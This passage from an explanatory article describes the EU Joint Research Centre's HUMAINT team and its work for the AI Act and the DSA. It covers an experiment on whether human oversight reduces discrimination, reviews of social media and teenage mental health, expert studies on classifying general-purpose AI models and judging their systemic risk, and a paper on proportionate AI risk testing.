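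Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for algorithmic transparency, was more concerned about the research. She told FedScoop that ECAT's papers did not draw on its privileged access to platforms, possibly for legal reasons. Its researchers were mostly doing reviews and traditional academic work, which she called useful but "not groundbreaking".

In a statement after FedScoop's visit, ECAT said that its research had supported the foundations of the AI Act and informed policymakers at every stage of the law. This is a reasonable case that the research is useful, but it doesn't address Helming's point about access to platforms. Confidentiality is probably part of the reason, because ECAT's staff contribute to open investigations.

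HUMAINT's researchers study recommender systems while colleagues in the same unit help build cases against the companies that run them, which is a possible conflict of interest. Helming did not accuse the Commission of interfering with the research, and she thought it helpful to have the researchers in the same building as the people supporting investigations. The JRC's general position is that it gives policymakers independent evidence.

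## What has the team contributed to EU law on platforms and AI?

According to Knowledge4Policy, HUMAINT's stated purpose in March 2026 was to support the EU's push for AI adoption and innovation while putting people's safety and fundamental rights first. Three of its four priorities carry over from its years in the CAS. The fourth, developing methods for trustworthy AI, is newer and more practical. It covers ways to test whether a system is fair and transparent, and whether people can oversee it properly.

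HUMAINT gives definitions, test methods and evidence to the people who write and enforce EU law on platforms and AI, so its influence on any particular rule is hard to trace.

### Support for the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The law bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, including hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these high-risk uses. The overseers are supposed to catch errors, discriminatory results and other harmful outputs, according to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind.

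A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers generally have to document the models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Some of the most advanced models also pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. Providers of these models must test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

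The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has supported work on the AI Act since 2020. Its teams advised on definitions, cybersecurity, liability and standards, according to the JRC's *Transparency & oversight*. AI Watch's list of HUMAINT publications from those years includes papers on the burden of proof when AI causes harm, the role of explainable AI in the Act, and how to document high-risk systems. In 2022 Hupont and colleagues surveyed applications of facial processing in the context of the proposed law.

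Another paper on the list, published in 2024 by David Fernández Llorca, Gómez and two colleagues, describes the terms that EU policymakers considered before the final agreement on the Act, including "AI system", "general purpose AI system", "foundation model" and "generative AI". Definitions took up so much effort because a legal duty applies only to what the definition covers.

The final GPAI chapter uses yet another term, "general-purpose AI model". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model". An internal JRC study in 2024 defined it roughly as a representation of something in the world that turns inputs into outputs by inference.

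Negotiators had settled the text in December 2023, before the paper on terminology came out, so the paper is better evidence of HUMAINT's expertise than of any change to the law.

### Does human oversight prevent discrimination?

Article 14 of the AI Act rests on the assumption that human oversight makes high-risk systems safer. In 2023 a JRC group that included Charisi, Escobar-Planas and Hupont worked with the EU Policy Lab to test whether such oversight reduces discrimination in hiring and lending. The Policy Lab, a Commission group, hosted a workshop on the findings. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

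The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. In one task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
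3. A further 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants, 12 times over. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one.

The professionals knew which kind of AI they had. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose well.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely, and even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still shifted their choices. Participants without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led participants to choose against Italians, while the fair AI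 did not reduce bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that human overseers were reluctant to take the AI's advice, whereas the usual worry is that people will approve whatever the computer recommends. The overseers still failed to stop the discrimination. They also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, German or Italian, and this preference affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

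The participants would mostly have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. Real recruiters can face the same conflict between fairness and results. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

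The stakes in the experiment were low, since participants earned about €4 to €6 on average, and adding up numbers does not represent most jobs well. But the researchers had told participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Recruiters rarely get such a clear warning, so oversight could work even less well in practice.

The "fair" label also needs some caution. The researchers first tried software designed to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they left both out. HUMAINT's study of juvenile justice had already found that removing nationality does not make a model fair. Leaving out both attributes also lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85% in the lending scenario.

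Gaudeul and colleagues recommended regularly checking the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, reviewing cases where people override the AI, and training overseers. Because the Act's wording was already settled, these recommendations apply to how organisations carry out Article 14. The EU Policy Lab (2025) put the result more strongly, writing that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. That September, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warned that adding a human overseer does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to avoid responsibility for a system's decisions.

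### Social media and adolescents' mental health

HUMAINT has studied harm to children's mental health, a risk that the DSA requires very large services to assess. *Social Media Use and adolescents' mental health and well-being* (Sala, Porcaro and Gómez, 2024) is a review of earlier reviews of the research. Porcaro, the doctoral student from the playlist study, had joined the JRC by then.

They screened 1,470 publications and read 61 in full. They excluded 18 that did not fit their criteria and 19 of low quality, which left 24 reviews covering 578 separate studies.

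Two reviews that pooled the results of earlier studies found a small positive correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms. In one of them, the risk of depression rose by 13% for each extra hour of use. Other reviews found no significant link. The correlation tended to be stronger for girls. Several reviews associated passive scrolling with worse outcomes than posting or messaging, though the evidence conflicts. Sala and colleagues also described benefits, including support from friends and help for young people recovering from eating disorders.

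Even where there is a correlation, it's hard to tell what causes it. Most of the studies looked at a single point in time, and depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed. Most also relied on people's own estimates of how long they spent on social media. Researchers still studied Facebook more than any other platform long after teenagers had moved on to others.

The most awkward gap for the Commission is in the evidence on platform design. The reviews dealt with design only in passing, mainly through the effects of "likes". Sala and colleagues' review gives regulators good reason to examine harm to teenagers, but it does not show which feature of a recommender system to change. The researchers argued that better design could help a whole population more easily than asking each user to be careful. They also wrote that limited access to platforms' data was holding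 research back, and discussed the DSA as an opportunity.

A newer JRC review avoids some of these weaknesses, although its authors may not belong to HUMAINT. Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos (2026) reviewed 55 studies, all of which followed people over time or ran experiments. They found no uniform link between social media use and poor mental health among young people. Associations were more consistent for problematic use and harmful experiences online, so the reviewers thought policies aimed only at cutting screen time would probably be imprecise.

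HUMAINT seems to be moving from reviewing the literature to testing systems. In March 2026, the Joint Research Centre advertised a post on protecting minors and listed benchmarks, user studies and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Such tests could show how a particular platform's algorithm affects young users, which is closer to what a DSA investigation needs.

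### Six studies on general-purpose AI

After the agreement of December 2023, the JRC studied what the GPAI chapter meant in technical terms. This internal study, done with two outside experts, mostly showed that more research was needed. The JRC therefore ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements the rules for GPAI models.

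The Joint Research Centre announced the resulting six studies on 14 October 2025. Each took up a different question:

- How should the amount of computation used in training count towards classifying a model?
- When is a model general-purpose?
- When has someone modified a model so much that it counts as a new one?
- Which models have "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models?
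- Can safety tests help to identify systemic risk?
- Should the number of people a model reaches count as well?

Gómez and Fernández Llorca were among the editors, but outsiders wrote the studies. The editors stressed that the studies give the authors' opinions, not the position of the Commission or the editors.

Some of the outside experts had been involved with HUMAINT before. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo both worked with Burden on the question of when a model is general-purpose. Martínez-Plumed was an author of HUMAINT's 2021 project report, and Hernández-Orallo had contributed to the working paper from the 2018 workshop.

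Burden and colleagues drew on HUMAINT's earlier study of AI and jobs, among other sources, for a list of 14 cognitive abilities. To keep testing manageable, they narrowed these down to four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator could test a model in each area, compare the results with human performance and combine them into one score. Burden and colleagues left the regulator to choose the pass mark.

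### How the experts would identify systemic risk

Two of the studies can work together as one procedure. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure capability, and Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, added tests of safety. It would go roughly like this:

1. Experts choose a varied set of benchmarks for general capability, such as GPQA-diamond for science questions and HumanEval for programming.
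2. They use a statistical method called principal components analysis to work out how much weight each benchmark should get, and combine a model's results into one measure.
3. Every GPAI model goes through this fairly cheap screening, along with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
4. Models that score below a minimum and raise no red flags usually need no further safety tests. The exceptions are models meant for sensitive areas, such as medical diagnosis.
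5. The remaining models go through more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological weapons.
6. The regulator considers both capability and safety results when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. For high-impact capabilities, it sets the threshold by reference to an existing model.

Vanschoren adds safety tests because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. Testing in tiers saves money but partly defeats the purpose of the safety tests, because the cheap first screening could miss such a model. A fairly weak model that happened to be good at helping with biological weapons might score below the minimum, raise no flags for manipulation or loss of control, and never reach the relevant test.

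It's also unclear how the two sets of results should combine. Under the Act, high-impact capabilities alone normally put a model in the systemic-risk category. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and good safety results might support that argument. But results that came from safeguards the provider had added would not help, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. Safety tests may be more useful for models that the Commission is considering adding to the category by a separate decision.

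Vanschoren acknowledged that safety benchmarks were immature and covered only some of the risks. The capability benchmarks become outdated quickly. The strongest models now answer nearly everything correctly on older tests such as HumanEval, so these tests no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated this and wanted an update every six months.

The study on reach proposed a simpler approach. Providers would report their number of users to the AI Office every month, according to *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Models with millions of users could then face extra oversight, much as very large platforms do under the DSA.

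### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, after the expert pool had finished its work and three months before the studies came out. It credited input from the pool, other experts and a public consultation. The guidelines rely mainly on training compute, the number of basic calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

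| Question | July 2025 guidelines | Proposals in the studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model general-purpose? | Over 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate language, or images or video from text | Test its abilities in four cognitive areas |
| Does a modified model count as a new one? | Yes, if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute | Look at how its behaviour has changed |
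| Does it pose systemic risk? | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold set in the Act itself | Consider capability, safety and number of users |

The Commission therefore did not adopt the main proposals for testing models directly. It considered a precise list of required capabilities unfeasible, and called compute an imperfect measure but the most suitable one for now. A provider can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas the experts' tests require a finished model. This matters because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can be well before the model is finished.

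Capabilities still matter in unusual cases. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. A provider that disputes its model's systemic-risk status can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also wrote that it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so the experts' methods could still be used.

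It is harder to identify what the pool changed. The study of compute thresholds is the closest match to the Commission's approach, but the guidelines do not link any particular rule to the experts' advice. One change has another explanation. The Commission revised its proposed threshold for GPAI models after deciding that some of its example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

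### How much testing is enough?

In 2026 Gómez and Fernández Llorca, with nine members of the AI Office's staff and several outside researchers, published a paper in *Science* on how demanding a regulator's tests should be. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) starts from proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires.

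They turned its three legal steps into questions about a test. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises these questions. The first is whether the test provides enough information about a specific risk. The second is whether a less burdensome test would provide comparable information. The third is whether the information is worth the burden. For example, if two tests were equally good at revealing whether a model could help with cyberattacks, but one required much more computing power, the regulator should prefer the one that required less.

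Such comparisons would require researchers who design tests to record how well each test works and how much time, data, computing power and access it needs. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the AI Office is not bound to use the method.
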